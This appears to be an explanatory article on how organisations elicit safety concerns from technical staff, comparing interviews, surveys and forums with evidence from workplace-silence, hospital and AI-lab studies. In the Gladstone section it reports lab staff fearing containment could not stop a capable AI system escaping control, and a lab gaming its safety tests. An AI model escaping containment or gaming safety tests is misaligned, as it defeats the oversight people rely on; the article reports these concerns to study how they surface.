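# Eliciting safety concerns from technical staff: interviews, anonymous surveys and open forums compared

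## What a safety concern is and why technical staff keep it to themselves

Eliciting safety concerns means asking the people who work closely with a system whether anything about it worries them. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and AI companies have reason to ask, because engineers and nurses often learn of a hazard well before the people in charge do, and do not always report it. *Walking the Plank* (2019), a report of three experiments at the London School of Economics, cites research linking such silence to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and an estimate that it contributes to a quarter of aviation accidents. Any such estimate is rough, because cockpit recorders do not capture concerns that co-pilots keep to themselves.

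A safety concern is a belief, held by someone who knows the work, that a system, decision or practice could cause serious harm. The belief may be wrong, and the person who holds it may be unable to prove it. It may be about a specific technical hazard. For example, an engineer at an AI company might find that the supposedly sealed environment in which her team tests a model has an open route to the internet, which a colleague can check in an afternoon. It may also be about a decision. If she thinks the company should not release the model before the testers have finished, she is questioning a choice made by someone above her, who will probably defend it. Or she may have no single fault or decision in mind, only a growing sense that the company puts deadlines ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. A concern like this about the organisation's direction is much harder to document, and it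 implies a criticism of everyone in charge.

Most large organisations already have standing channels for safety concerns, such as a hotline, an incident-reporting form or an ombudsman. To use one, an employee has to decide without prompting that what she knows deserves a report, and then make it. In elicitation, somebody asks first and she answers. Disclosure means that she tells the asker about a concern she holds.

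People who ask staff about safety concerns usually promise them anonymity or confidentiality. An answer is anonymous if nobody, including the asker, can link it to a person, and confidential if the asker knows who gave it and promises not to tell. Someone who answers confidentially has to trust the asker, who may later come under pressure from a boss or a lawyer. Anonymity requires trust in the set-up instead, which can be hard in a team of six because a single technical detail may identify the writer.

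An organisation can ask staff about safety concerns in three main ways. In an interview, one person talks privately with one member of staff and can follow up on the answers. An anonymous survey puts the same written questions to everybody and hides who gave which answers. An open forum is any setting where colleagues can see or hear what is said, such as a meeting, a written thread or an open letter. All three invite staff to speak, whereas a hotline relies on them to come forward unprompted. The methods help with different obstacles, and following a concern from the start shows which.

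### From noticing to telling

Before disclosing a hazard, a person has to recognise it, judge it worth raising, expect someone to respond, weigh the possible consequences of speaking up, and find an occasion to do so. People don't go through these steps in order, but it is useful to separate them because a concern can be lost at any step, and the remedy depends on which one.

The London experiments suggest that people can recognise a hazard without being concerned about it. The researchers told participants that the study was about creativity and had them evaluate uses for a wooden plank, with a note stating how much weight it could carry. A research assistant then made clear that she or he was about to use the plank in a way that looked dangerous. In one version, the assistant sat on a plank with a stated limit of 42 kg. Participants' reported concern predicted whether they spoke up, but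 their belief that the plank might break did not. In the final version, the assistant walked across a plank with a stated limit of 30 kg; 82% of participants thought it could break, but only 68% reported concern.

Of the 51 people in that last experiment who said they had been concerned, 26 raised their concern and 25 did not. Those who kept quiet worried more about looking like a trouble-maker, giving offence and making a mistake. The participants were mostly students dealing with a stranger who had no say over their careers, so fear for one's job cannot fully explain silence at work. However, participants were asked whether they had been concerned only after the event, and some of those who had said nothing may have found it more comfortable to report that nothing had worried them.

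An interviewer can help staff recognise a concern and judge whether it is worth raising by asking about the work itself, noticing anything odd in the answers, and saying that small doubts are welcome. A survey can prompt people only on subjects its writer thought to include, though an open box lets them add others. Only a forum lets staff combine what they have seen. One engineer mentions a strange log entry, another has seen the same thing on a different machine, and together they recognise a hazard that each had dismissed. But if colleagues shrug, the engineer may become more convinced that the log entry doesn't matter.

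Whether staff expect a response to a safety concern depends a good deal on what happened the last time they raised one. LSE's *Listening that saves lives* (2025) describes a tool that Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie built to classify how people respond to safety concerns. They developed it on 45 flightdeck transcripts from aviation incidents between 1962 and 2023 and tested it on 150 more. Some listeners acted on the concern, openly declined to, asked questions or added detail. Others dismissed it or gave it what the researchers call token listening. A first officer who has met token listening a few times has reason to expect little from the next warning. Asking staff about their concerns may revive the expectation of a response, most plausibly when they can see that the asker is able to act on the answer. An anonymous survey is weaker here, because nobody can privately tell a commenter what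 came of her comment.

An anonymous survey makes it easier to raise a concern because, if the anonymity holds, no one can punish or label the writer. A confidential interview helps less, and how much it helps depends on who is asking, especially on whether the interviewer is a manager. An open forum usually makes speaking up harder because of evaluation apprehension, the tendency to hold back because others will judge what one says.

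All three methods give staff an occasion to raise concerns. This matters more than it may seem, because a busy person with a vague worry may never otherwise reach a moment when raising it is the obvious thing to do.

### What employees withhold

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) is the best-known account of what people keep to themselves at work. It draws on interviews with 40 full-time employees in consulting, financial services, new media, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. The interviewees came from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university, were promised confidentiality, and spoke for 25 to 45 minutes each. Thirty-four of the 40 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise with a superior an issue they thought important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking to those above them about problems, and 23%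 said they did not. Most of the rest could talk about a particular task or project but not about the organisation more broadly. The engineer's open internet route is the first kind of issue, and her worry about deadlines is the second.

People most often felt unable to raise the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked and suggestions for improving it (35%). Next came pay (27.5%), disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%), career worries and ethical or fairness issues (20% each), harassment or abuse (17.5%), and conflict with a co-worker (15%). Few of these are safety concerns in themselves, but reporting a hazard in a technical system very often means raising one of them. Someone who reports a gap in a test procedure, for example, is also commenting on the work of whoever designed it.

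Milliken and colleagues also grouped the reasons people gave for staying silent. People could give several reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. The right-hand column relates each reason to the steps from noticing a concern to telling someone about it.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 | Where it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% | Expected response and cost |
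| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | Cost |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% | Expected response and cost |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | Cost |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% | Expected response |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | Cost |
| Worry about harming or upsetting someone else | 20% | Cost |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% | Expected response and cost |

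More people named a bad label or a damaged relationship than named the loss of a job or promotion. The researchers' explanation is that a label does gradual harm. Colleagues trust someone less once they see her as a complainer, and they leave her out of discussions. Her work gets harder without their cooperation, and eventually her career suffers. This seems at least as plausible for technical staff, who need colleagues to review their work and lend them time on equipment, as it does for consultants.

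Judging by the table, anonymity would address the fear of retaliation and most of the fear of being labelled. It would not help the quarter who thought speaking up was pointless, or the fifth who did not want to get somebody else into trouble.

The table does not cover the first step, noticing a hazard, because interviewees cannot report hazards they missed. The authors acknowledge that the sample was small, young and fairly inexperienced, and that the study relied on memory. They also suspect that MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up, in which case silence was more common than the 85% suggests. However, the organisers had described the study as being about speaking to superiors, so students with a story to tell may have been keener to volunteer. The percentages are therefore best read as a rough ranking. *Sounds of Silence*, by Morrison and Milliken, adds a little support,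 citing a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that their colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uneasy about raising it. Much of the department knew about a problem that management was unaware of. This matters for the choice of method, because staff in such a case do not need help recognising the problem, and one candid answer might be enough to bring it to management's attention.

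Psychologists call the general reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect", a term that goes back to work by Rosen and Tesser in 1970. Milliken and colleagues review studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to their superiors. They apparently did this most when they hoped for promotion and did not trust their supervisor, though the evidence on this is inconsistent. H. Jeff Smith and Mark Keil later applied the idea to software development, with a theoretical model of why junior staff who know that a project is failing do not tell the executives who could stop it.

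### Beliefs that nobody tests

Staff may stay silent even without a bad experience, so a manager's decent behaviour may not be enough to make them speak up. One reason is that people hold implicit voice theories, which are assumptions they rarely question about the situations in which it is dangerous or improper to raise something at work. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) identified such beliefs through interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to check whether they were common elsewhere, and developed questionnaire measures for five of them. The measures helped to explain silence beyond other known influences. *The importance of psychological safety*, an article by Edmondson in HR Magazine, reports that there were more than 230 interviews, all with employees of a high-tech company, and that she was surprised to find people holding back ideas for improvement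 as well as bad news.

Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as "voice"* summarises the five beliefs: whoever created a process will take a suggestion about it as an attack; staff should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution; they should not go over the boss's head; they should not embarrass the boss in front of the group; and speaking up harms their careers.

None of these beliefs is foolish, and in some offices all five are true. But a person who acts on them never finds out whether they are true in her office, because she says nothing, nothing bad happens, and silence seems to have been the right choice. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes the beliefs as something employees absorb over time from their dealings with authority, which would mean that a new head of safety inherits the caution that earlier bosses taught. Announcing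 that staff are welcome to raise concerns does not change that caution. A direct question from somebody who plainly wants the answer at least gives the person a chance to discover that her belief was wrong.

The beliefs also affect the three methods differently. The rule against embarrassing the boss in public applies fully in a meeting but hardly at all in a private conversation. The rule about having solid data applies to all three methods, and it probably affects engineers and researchers most, because they are trained not to make claims they cannot support. It would stop people from raising early, half-formed worries, which are the ones an organisation has most time to act on.

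### When the reporting channel puts people off

The clearest case of that filter comes from hospitals, where the organisation itself had created it. *Making soft intelligence hard* (Martin, Aveling and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 165 people at three academic hospitals in two countries: 57 leaders and senior managers, and 108 frontline staff. One of the hospitals had commissioned the work after a serious case of harm to patients. Outsiders conducted the confidential interviews by telephone, deleted the recordings after transcription and kept no link between transcripts and names.

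The hospitals all had plenty of ways to report a problem, including online incident systems, staff surveys and regular conferences on deaths and complications. Their leaders said they wanted to hear everything, and seemed sincere, but they responded to concerns by formalising them. One medical director explained that when a receptionist came to him worried that something would happen again, the almost universal reply was to agree and tell her to fill out an incident report. There were good reasons for this, since a formal process protects the accused, gives both sides a hearing and holds up if a union or a court examines it.

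Frontline staff saw the same process as a reason to keep quiet. They expected to have to back up a suspicion with evidence, including dates and times, and doubted that what they had would survive scrutiny. They also feared being partly responsible for the consequences; one nurse did not want to be responsible for someone getting fired. Many of their worries were too vague for a procedure designed to produce a finding. Martin and colleagues call this kind of knowledge "soft intelligence", meaning what people close to the work know or sense but indicators don't capture. They argue that trying to turn it into hard evidence can lose more information than it gains.

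Staff's willingness to speak up depended on the kind of concern. A professor at one of the hospitals thought staff were fairly comfortable reporting that a medication had come up with the wrong dose, but completely uncomfortable reporting anything about a colleague's behaviour, and believed such concerns would never come up on a safety round. At another hospital, two junior doctors independently noticed that the senior physician in their clinic smelled of alcohol. Although their matching observations pointed to an immediate danger to patients, they discussed what to do for about three days before going to their programme director.

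Some managers in the study worked around the problem by keeping information gathering separate from acting on it, so that people could mention something without starting a process, and by becoming familiar to frontline staff before anything went wrong. One physician found informal coffee sessions with nurses helpful, and said that conversations presented as being about patient safety tended to become stilted. At one hospital, however, colleagues talked informally at length about a clinician's mistakes before anybody addressed them formally, partly because they knew her career was at stake. The researchers consider formal channels vital, but argue that no improvements will make them suitable for every kind of concern.

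This evidence is limited because the researchers relied on interviews and could not check what anyone had actually done. All three hospitals were large and interested in their safety culture, and everyone interviewed had volunteered. The researchers also did not count the hazards that formal reporting had missed, so the number is unknown. The mechanism is still convincing because it does not require anyone to act in bad faith, and nothing about it is specific to medicine. If an AI company responds to every hunch about a model's behaviour by requesting a reproducible test case, it should expect staff to report fewer hunches.

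### No list to check against

A method's yield is the number and kind of distinct concerns it brings up. The method with the highest yield is not necessarily the best. Yield can be counted, but no organisation has a complete list of the concerns its staff hold, so nobody can say whether forty disclosures represent most of them or a tenth.

A longer list of concerns may not be more accurate, either. In the London experiments, some participants warned the assistant even though they said afterwards that they had not been concerned. This was true of 8 of the 40 unconcerned participants in one study and 7 of 24 in the next. They may have been thinking aloud, being careful, or misreporting how they had felt. Someone who makes it very clear that she wants concerns will presumably collect more warnings of this kind. People also misreport what they did. *Walking the Plank* compared what participants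 said they had done with what they had been seen to do, and found that about one in five had it wrong, with the errors leaning towards claiming to have spoken up. That should worry anyone who measures openness by asking staff whether they feel free to speak, as much of the research on silence does.

The plank could carry at least 125 kg, so every warning about it was mistaken. The warnings were still sincere, or at least well meant, and reasonable given the information available.

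A partial remedy is to check concerns afterwards and count only those that turn out to be right. This works for the open internet route, but badly for a doubt about a decision, since the company may release the model early without anything going wrong, and hardly at all for a worry about where the organisation is heading. Counting only verified concerns would therefore favour whichever method is best at collecting reports of equipment faults, which the hospital staff were already fairly willing to report. The London researchers could count cases of silence only because they had planted the hazard themselves, and they still had to take each participant's word for whether it had caused concern.

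## Interviewing staff one to one

A private interview can bring out worries that are still too vague to write on a form, but how well it does so depends heavily on the interviewer's skill. An interviewer who asks poor questions can come away with a list of concerns that the staff never held.

Much of the practical advice comes from accident investigation. For example, the Construction Safety Research Alliance (CSRA), a partnership of companies and researchers, wrote *A Guide To High-Quality Incident Information Collection From Interviews* for people who interview workers after an injury or a near miss. Asking about concerns is harder because there may be no accident to discuss, but easier because nobody is looking for a culprit yet.

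### Choosing people

An organisation can pick interviewees at random, by role, or by asking each person who else to talk to. Random selection protects interviewees, because colleagues can't infer from an invitation what someone knows. It is also the best way to estimate how common a concern is, but many of the interviews will be with people who work far from any hazard. To choose by role, the interviewer lists the parts of the system and finds someone who builds, tests or repairs each one.

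Referrals turn up people who don't stand out on an organisation chart, such as the engineer everyone goes to when the test environment breaks. But people tend to recommend colleagues they like and agree with, and anyone who makes a referral can guess who will be interviewed next. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, recruiting seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and referrals. They sensibly asked interviewees to suggest people who might have a different angle or disagree with them.

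For most organisations it makes sense to choose interviewees by role first, then add a few people at random and use referrals to fill the gaps. The interviewer should come from outside the team's chain of command if possible, and record how each person was chosen.

### What to promise and how to begin

CSRA warns interviewers not to make promises they can't keep, and especially not to give assurances about blame or consequences. An interviewer can make promises about what she controls, such as who will see her notes, when she will delete a recording, and in what form anyone's words will appear, but she can't promise that nobody will guess who said them. She should also explain before the first question what she will do if she hears about an immediate danger, because an engineer who learns halfway through that her promises don't cover some answers has reason to stop talking.

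The script Field and colleagues read to their participants is a good model. Participants heard that they could skip any question, that the researchers would transcribe the recording within 48 hours and then normally delete it, and that until then participants could withdraw or change their answers. They also heard that the researchers would generalise any detail that might identify someone. Each person was read the label that would appear beside her quotations, which gave her occupation and type of institution, so she could judge how many people it fitted.

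The guide recommends a quiet, private room without a desk between the two people. It adds that many workers are more comfortable out on the job, where a walk-through also helps the interviewer understand the work. For an engineer, that might mean sitting with her at her screen while she shows how a test runs. The drawback is that colleagues can see the meeting, and a shared calendar may show it too. This matters less if the whole team is interviewed.

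The interviewer starts by introducing herself, explaining what the conversation is for, and asking how the person is doing. Then she asks what an ordinary day looks like, which is easy to answer and gives her enough background to understand the later answers.

### Starting from an event

*The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) describes an interview method that grew out of wartime work on selecting aircrew for the US Army Air Forces. The interviewer asks the person to recall a specific occasion when something affected the outcome, for better or worse. She then asks what led up to it, what people did and how it ended, in that order. She asks what the person thinks of it only after collecting these details.

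The technique is useful with experts, who often can't put what they know into general terms but can describe how they dealt with a particular case. In *Development and Evaluation of the NOTSS Behaviour Rating System for Intraoperative Surgery*, Yule, Flin and colleagues (2009) used it with 27 consultant surgeons to identify the non-technical skills surgeons rely on in the operating theatre.

Asking about a specific event also helps when technical staff keep quiet because they believe nobody should raise a problem without solid data. An engineer who would never claim that the test environment is unsafe may readily describe something odd that happened on Tuesday. But the technique relies on memory and favours recent, striking events. It may miss a hazard that has not yet caused an event, or a slow decline in how carefully people test, so the later questions have to move beyond the event.

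The left-hand column below lists questions to ask an engineer at an AI company, in order. The right-hand column covers the same topics with leading questions.

| Open question | Leading version |
|---|---|
| What have you been working on this past month? | You've been under a lot of pressure lately, haven't you? |
| Tell me about a time in that work when a test did something you didn't expect. | Tell me about a time when the test environment wasn't secure. |
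| What did you notice first? | Was that when you realised the model could reach the internet? |
| What happened next, and who else saw it? | Why didn't anybody report it? |
| How did it end? | So management ignored it? |
| What could have happened if nobody had noticed? | Could it have been a catastrophe? |
| Where else might the same thing happen? | I suppose the other environments have the same fault? |
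| Thinking about the team's work as a whole, what worries you, if anything? | Would you agree that the company puts deadlines ahead of safety? |
| What should I have asked you that I didn't? | I think we've covered everything, haven't we? |

With the open questions, the interviewer first asks the engineer to describe one event fully, then asks what it could have led to and where it could recur, and only then asks about the organisation. By then she has something specific to base a general worry on, or may realise that she doesn't have one. The words "if anything" make it easier for her to say so.

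An engineer could answer most of the questions in the right-hand column with "yes" or "I suppose so". The notes would then record an insecure environment, a negligent management and a company that puts deadlines first, although she had volunteered none of it. Asking why nobody reported the problem is harmful in a different way, because it accuses her and her colleagues of a failure before she has finished the story. CSRA advises against asking "why" directly, since people often hear it as a challenge, and suggests "how" and "what" instead. The guide also recommends ending with something like the last open question, because people may open up at that point.

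### Probing and taking notes

When an answer is slow, interviewers tend to rephrase the question. In the research behind the guide, rephrasing often changed what was being asked, so the guide recommends waiting in silence. It also advises against frequent interruptions, even though a broad question can produce a long monologue that is hard to follow. The interviewer can note each point as it comes up and return to them one at a time.

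Two follow-up questions are especially useful with technical staff. Asking "How do you know?" separates what an engineer saw from what she heard or worked out. Asking "Where would I look to see it myself?" can turn a worry into something a colleague could check without knowing who raised it.

According to CSRA, interviewers who are anxious not to blame anyone may avoid asking what people did and stick to safer subjects, such as plans, resources and schedules. They could then miss safety concerns, because the competence of a colleague or boss was what Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had most often felt unable to raise. The interviewer has to be willing to ask calmly about people's actions.

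A recording helps with analysis but makes some people uncomfortable, and the guide says to respect any hesitancy. It recommends a separate note-taker so that the interviewer can concentrate on the conversation. This may not be worth it for a sensitive concern, because the engineer then has to trust two people. Sending a recording to an outside transcription service also gives another party access to it, and the service may still have a copy after the interviewer deletes theirs.

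To keep notes unattributed, the interviewer can replace the engineer's name with a code and store the key elsewhere or destroy it. Separate columns for the engineer's own words, her direct observations and the interviewer's comments also help. Technical detail is the hardest part, because the detail that lets someone check a concern may also show who raised it. Often the interviewer can record the hazard without recording who noticed it or how. "The test environment has an open route to the internet" could have come from anyone with access to the network, whereas "an engineer noticed it while debugging the March evaluation" may point to one person. Before they finish, the interviewer should read the concern back and ask the engineer what in it would identify her. Agreeing on the wording then also makes it less likely that the interviewer will have to return with questions, which has its own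 risks.

### When to stop

A single interview can end when the topics are covered and nothing new is coming up. Deciding when to stop interviewing altogether is harder. Researchers often rely on saturation, the point at which further interviews add few or no new themes.

The best-known estimate of how many interviews a study needs comes from Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*. They used 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria, mostly sex workers, about how women discuss sex and how honestly people answer researchers' questions about it. They labelled each distinct point with a code and counted the new codes after every six interviews. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73%) had appeared after six interviews and 100 (92%) after twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews then added five codes, only one of which was new in substance.

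*How Many Interviews Are Enough?* concludes that 12 interviews should be enough to understand the common perceptions and experiences of a fairly similar group, provided that everyone answers much the same questions and the subject is narrow. FHI 360's *Riddle me this* reports a later study in which themes emerged somewhat more slowly, typically taking 8 interviews to reach 80% of them and 16 to reach 90%. Braun and Clarke object to researchers treating saturation, the point at which new interviews add no new themes, as an unquestioned rule for setting sample size.

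Interviews can reach saturation on common themes before they uncover safety concerns that only a few people raise. Of the 36 codes that Guest and colleagues found most often across the 60 interviews, 35 had appeared within the first twelve. Fourteen codes first appeared in later interviews, and only one of them became common. The percentages also come from comparing early interviews with later ones, so they leave out anything that nobody mentioned.

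Only one or two people may know about a hazard. Suppose a department has 100 staff and an interviewer talks to twelve of them, picked at random. If half the department knows about a problem, she is almost certain to meet someone who does. If only two people know, the chance of missing both is 88/100 × 87/99, or about 77%, so she has a 23% chance of meeting at least one of them. If only one person knows, her chance of meeting that person is 12%. To have a 90% chance of meeting at least one of the two, she would need 69 interviews. Even then, whoever she met would have to remember the hazard and be willing to mention it.

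The themes could look complete before the interviews have uncovered every concern. All twelve people interviewed might complain that deadlines crowd out testing, and the last four interviews might add nothing new, while the one engineer who knows about the open internet route has not been interviewed. It is safer to stop only when the interviewer has talked to someone who knows each part of the system well, and to check a concern even if only one person raised it.

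### The Gladstone interviews

In November 2022 the US State Department commissioned a report on the risks of AI from Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm founded the year before. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) developed the resulting action plan, *Defense in Depth*, over thirteen months and talked to more than 200 people. The plan recommended export controls, a new regulatory agency and legal liability for AI developers.

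Some of those people worked at the companies building the most advanced systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to Perrigo (2024), *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, in TIME. TIME received excerpts of concerns that lab employees had shared privately with the report's authors, without the names of the employees or their companies. One person worried that a lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought that their lab's containment measures could not stop a highly capable system from escaping its control, although the lab expected to build one soon. Others feared that their labs' security would not withstand determined attempts to steal their models. The report also cited an expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices, who judged that the lab was gaming its safety tests.

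If the authors reported these conversations faithfully, they show that some people inside leading AI companies had serious concerns and would share them privately with outsiders. According to Jeremie Harris, a co-author, many of them were weighing the likelihood that they would lose their influence over future decisions if they went public. A public letter would probably have missed these people. A concern also doesn't have to be common to matter, since one report of weak containment from someone well placed is reason enough to inspect the containment.

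The interviews cannot show how widespread the concerns were. The executive summary lists government officials, cloud providers, safety organisations and security experts before "formal and informal contacts" at the labs, and it does not say how many contacts there were. TheStreet's article *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) made this harder to see by describing more than 200 interviews with AI researchers, labs and executives. The report attributes its judgement about security to "many" of the labs' technical staff, which could mean five people or fifty. Readers of the excerpts also could not tell what the interviewers had asked, whether two excerpts came from the same company, or whether other employees there disagreed. The word "lax" came from the report, and the employee may have said something milder or harsher.

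OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME. Three months later Google DeepMind told The Washington Times (2024) that it took security seriously and that safety had always been a core part of its work, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. It is hard to see how the companies could have given a useful answer, since a company can't rebut or easily investigate a charge against an unnamed lab. Hiding the company's name protected the people who had talked, but it also meant that no particular company had to answer.

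Critics focused on the report's tone and its authors' interests. David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that there was a lot of hype but also many real threats. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* argued that the release appeared to double as promotion for a new political action committee. Mark Beall, a co-author, had launched such a committee. In VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Harris answered that the committee was entirely independent of Gladstone, which had taken no outside funding and played no part in the timing of the launch.

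The people who chose the excerpts were also arguing for a policy, and readers could not compare the excerpts with the rest of the interviews. None of this shows that the interviews were inaccurate, but publishing the questions, the number of lab employees interviewed and the number who raised each concern would have addressed much of the problem without naming anybody.

### A study that published its method

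In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about the prospect of AI systems automating AI research, which might then speed up AI progress. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They had invited 182 people, so about 14% agreed to take part. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

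Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews people said it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. The paper is inconsistent about how many expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems to themselves. The abstract gives 17 of 25, while the results give half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

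These counts describe only these 25 people, not AI researchers in general. The team looked for authors who had written about self-improving AI, and people who find the subject important were probably more willing to spend an hour on it. The researchers say that the sample was not random and that they are not claiming a consensus.

Because the paper includes the questions, readers can also check for leading ones. One question asks whether interviewees imagine AI progress feeding back on itself and gives an example of how it might, which introduces the central idea before they have raised it. The next question partly offsets this by asking whether they are sceptical of any part of the idea.

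Only three interviews included the worry that commercial incentives would work against safety, a theme prominent in the Gladstone excerpts. This doesn't show that the worry had faded by 2025, because Field and colleagues asked mainly about a technology and how organisations in general might use it, and hardly at all about safety at the interviewee's own workplace. Guest and colleagues point out that when someone doesn't mention a thing in an open-ended interview, that doesn't show it is absent or unimportant. The participants from frontier companies did report that colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI and that their employers encouraged it. This may well be true, but it is also something a current employee can comfortably say on a recording.

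### Finding the faults in the notes

Readers can identify leading questions only if the notes include the questions. They can then check who used a word first. If "reckless" appears in the interviewer's question and then in the answer, it is weak evidence of what the engineer thinks. Very short answers are another sign of leading questions, as is the same unusual phrase in the notes from interviews with several people who don't work together.

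Selective recruitment can't be detected from the notes of a single interview, however good they are, but it can be detected from a list of the people invited, if someone kept one. The list might show that nine of twelve interviewees were found through the same first contact, or that everyone from the operations team declined. Field and colleagues report how many people they invited and how they found those who took part, but not how many of the 157 who didn't take part worked at companies and how many at universities. A reader therefore can't tell whether employees of AI companies were more likely to stay away.

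Quotations can identify people even when the notes contain no names. Project titles, dates, favourite expressions and rare combinations of jobs all help readers work out who is speaking. The same study promised to generalise affiliations, but an appendix names one doctoral student's university. The student may have agreed to this, since participants could review their quotations. The paper also gives each participant a fixed number, which lets readers follow one person's reasoning but also lets a colleague who recognises one remark find that person's other quotations. For concerns about an employer, it would be safer to leave the quotations unlinked.

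Distortion in the interviewer's summary is the hardest fault to spot, because summarizing makes the notes look better. The summary drops doubts and qualifications, so "I'm not sure anyone has checked the network rules since March" becomes "containment is inadequate". "Many" or "most" without a count is a warning sign. Even careful researchers can make this mistake. In their abstract, Field and colleagues list the concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, but they counted it in only six interviews. Keeping the person's exact words next to the summary lets someone else catch the change, and shows whoever has to act on the concern that the first step is to check the network rules.

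## How the interviewer's status changes what people say

An engineer who has found an open route to the internet in her team's test environment will probably describe it differently depending on who asks. She might tell her manager that it is a small problem she is already fixing. Over lunch with a colleague, she might name the person who set up the network and mention how slowly he answers messages. An outside auditor who asks about something else may get an accurate answer that doesn't mention the route. If the company has a chatbot that interviews staff, she might type out the whole story, or type nothing because she doesn't know who will read it.

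Interviewer status means the interviewer's position relative to the engineer being interviewed: manager, peer, outsider or machine. It affects what the engineer risks by answering, how much of the answer the interviewer understands, and whether anyone acts on it. No interviewer does well on all three. For example, the person best placed to get a concern addressed may also decide the engineer's pay.

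The table shows what to expect in her case. It lists her direct manager separately from more senior leaders because people seem to hold back with each for different reasons.

| Asker | What she stands to lose | What the asker can understand and act on | What she is likely to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct manager | Pay, good assignments, an easy working relationship | Knows the work; can fix problems inside the team but often not beyond it | The manager's own decisions and her teammates' mistakes |
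| Senior leader | The good opinion of someone who barely knows her, and of the manager she has bypassed | May lack the detail; controls budgets and other departments | Hunches, and doubts about the leader's plans |
| Peer | Her reputation for competence, and her privacy if the peer gossips | Understands nearly everything; can rarely order a change | Whatever "everyone knows", and gaps in her own knowledge |
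| Outsider | Little, unless her employer treats the conversation as a leak | Depends on expertise and access; can report or publish but seldom fix | Background she doesn't think to explain, and company secrets |
| Machine | Depends on who reads the transcript | Can ask follow-up questions; can fix nothing unless someone acts on the transcript | Anything she wouldn't put in writing to her employer |

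The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Researchers have run randomised trials in which managers or machines asked the questions, but none with engineers or about hazards in AI systems. Almost all the evidence on peers comes from interviewers' reflections on their own interviews.

### When the boss asks

Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, found that leaders further up affect whether staff speak up nearly as much as the immediate boss, who is the usual focus of advice on the subject. They conducted 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, in two manufacturing units and two research and development units that differed markedly in how staff had answered a company survey about speaking up. When interviewees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them, whom Detert and Treviño call skip-level leaders, almost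 as often as their own boss.

Interviewees held back from immediate supervisors and skip-level leaders for different reasons, according to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study. With immediate supervisors, a sense of futility outweighed fear by roughly 1.8 to 1, because people thought their boss lacked the power to do anything. With skip-level leaders, fear was the bigger problem, and those who saw no point in speaking assumed that the leader wouldn't care. Much of the fear was closer to an automatic deference to rank and had nothing to do with how the leader had behaved, so a senior leader who is as approachable as a good supervisor may still hear less.

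The engineer would find it easier to tell her manager, but her manager may not be able to make the network team act. A vice-president could have the route closed the same day, but she would want to be very sure of her facts before telling him. Which leader matters most also varies with the work. The plant director mattered most in the manufacturing units and the divisional leader in research and development, because they could settle each unit's main uncertainties.

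Some companies try to get around the problem with skip-level meetings, in which a senior manager talks to staff without their own boss in the room. The senior manager is then asking employees to go over their boss's head, which some of them may believe nobody should do. *Being Bypassed*, an exploratory study of how frontline technology managers in the US experience these meetings, describes them as widespread in industry but little researched. Psych Safety adds that relying on formal arrangements such as scripted skip-level meetings and hotlines may make employees feel less safe, because their existence suggests that speaking up is dangerous. One of Detert and Treviño's interviewees asked who paid the ombudsman's salary. The finding about formal arrangements rests on what people said in interviews, however, and employees might feel even less safe at a company without them.

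Managers still have a good reason to ask, because they can act on the answer. Confidentiality doesn't help people who expect no response, but when someone mentions the open route on Tuesday and the manager closes it on Thursday, the whole team sees that it was worth mentioning. In later work on whom employees speak to, Detert et al. suggest that people choose their issues and words more carefully with a boss than with co-workers, but are also more hopeful that something will come of it.

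### Executives on the ward

The best tests of this argument come from hospitals, where executives visit wards to ask staff about safety. In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 11 of the 23 units in a large teaching hospital to receive visits and the other 12 to carry on as before. Six executives went to units they themselves supervised, about once every four weeks, for three visits of 30 to 60 minutes. They said comments would stay confidential and nobody would be held accountable for revealing an error or voicing a concern. Then they asked about near misses, recent harm to patients, and what was likely to cause the next case of harm.

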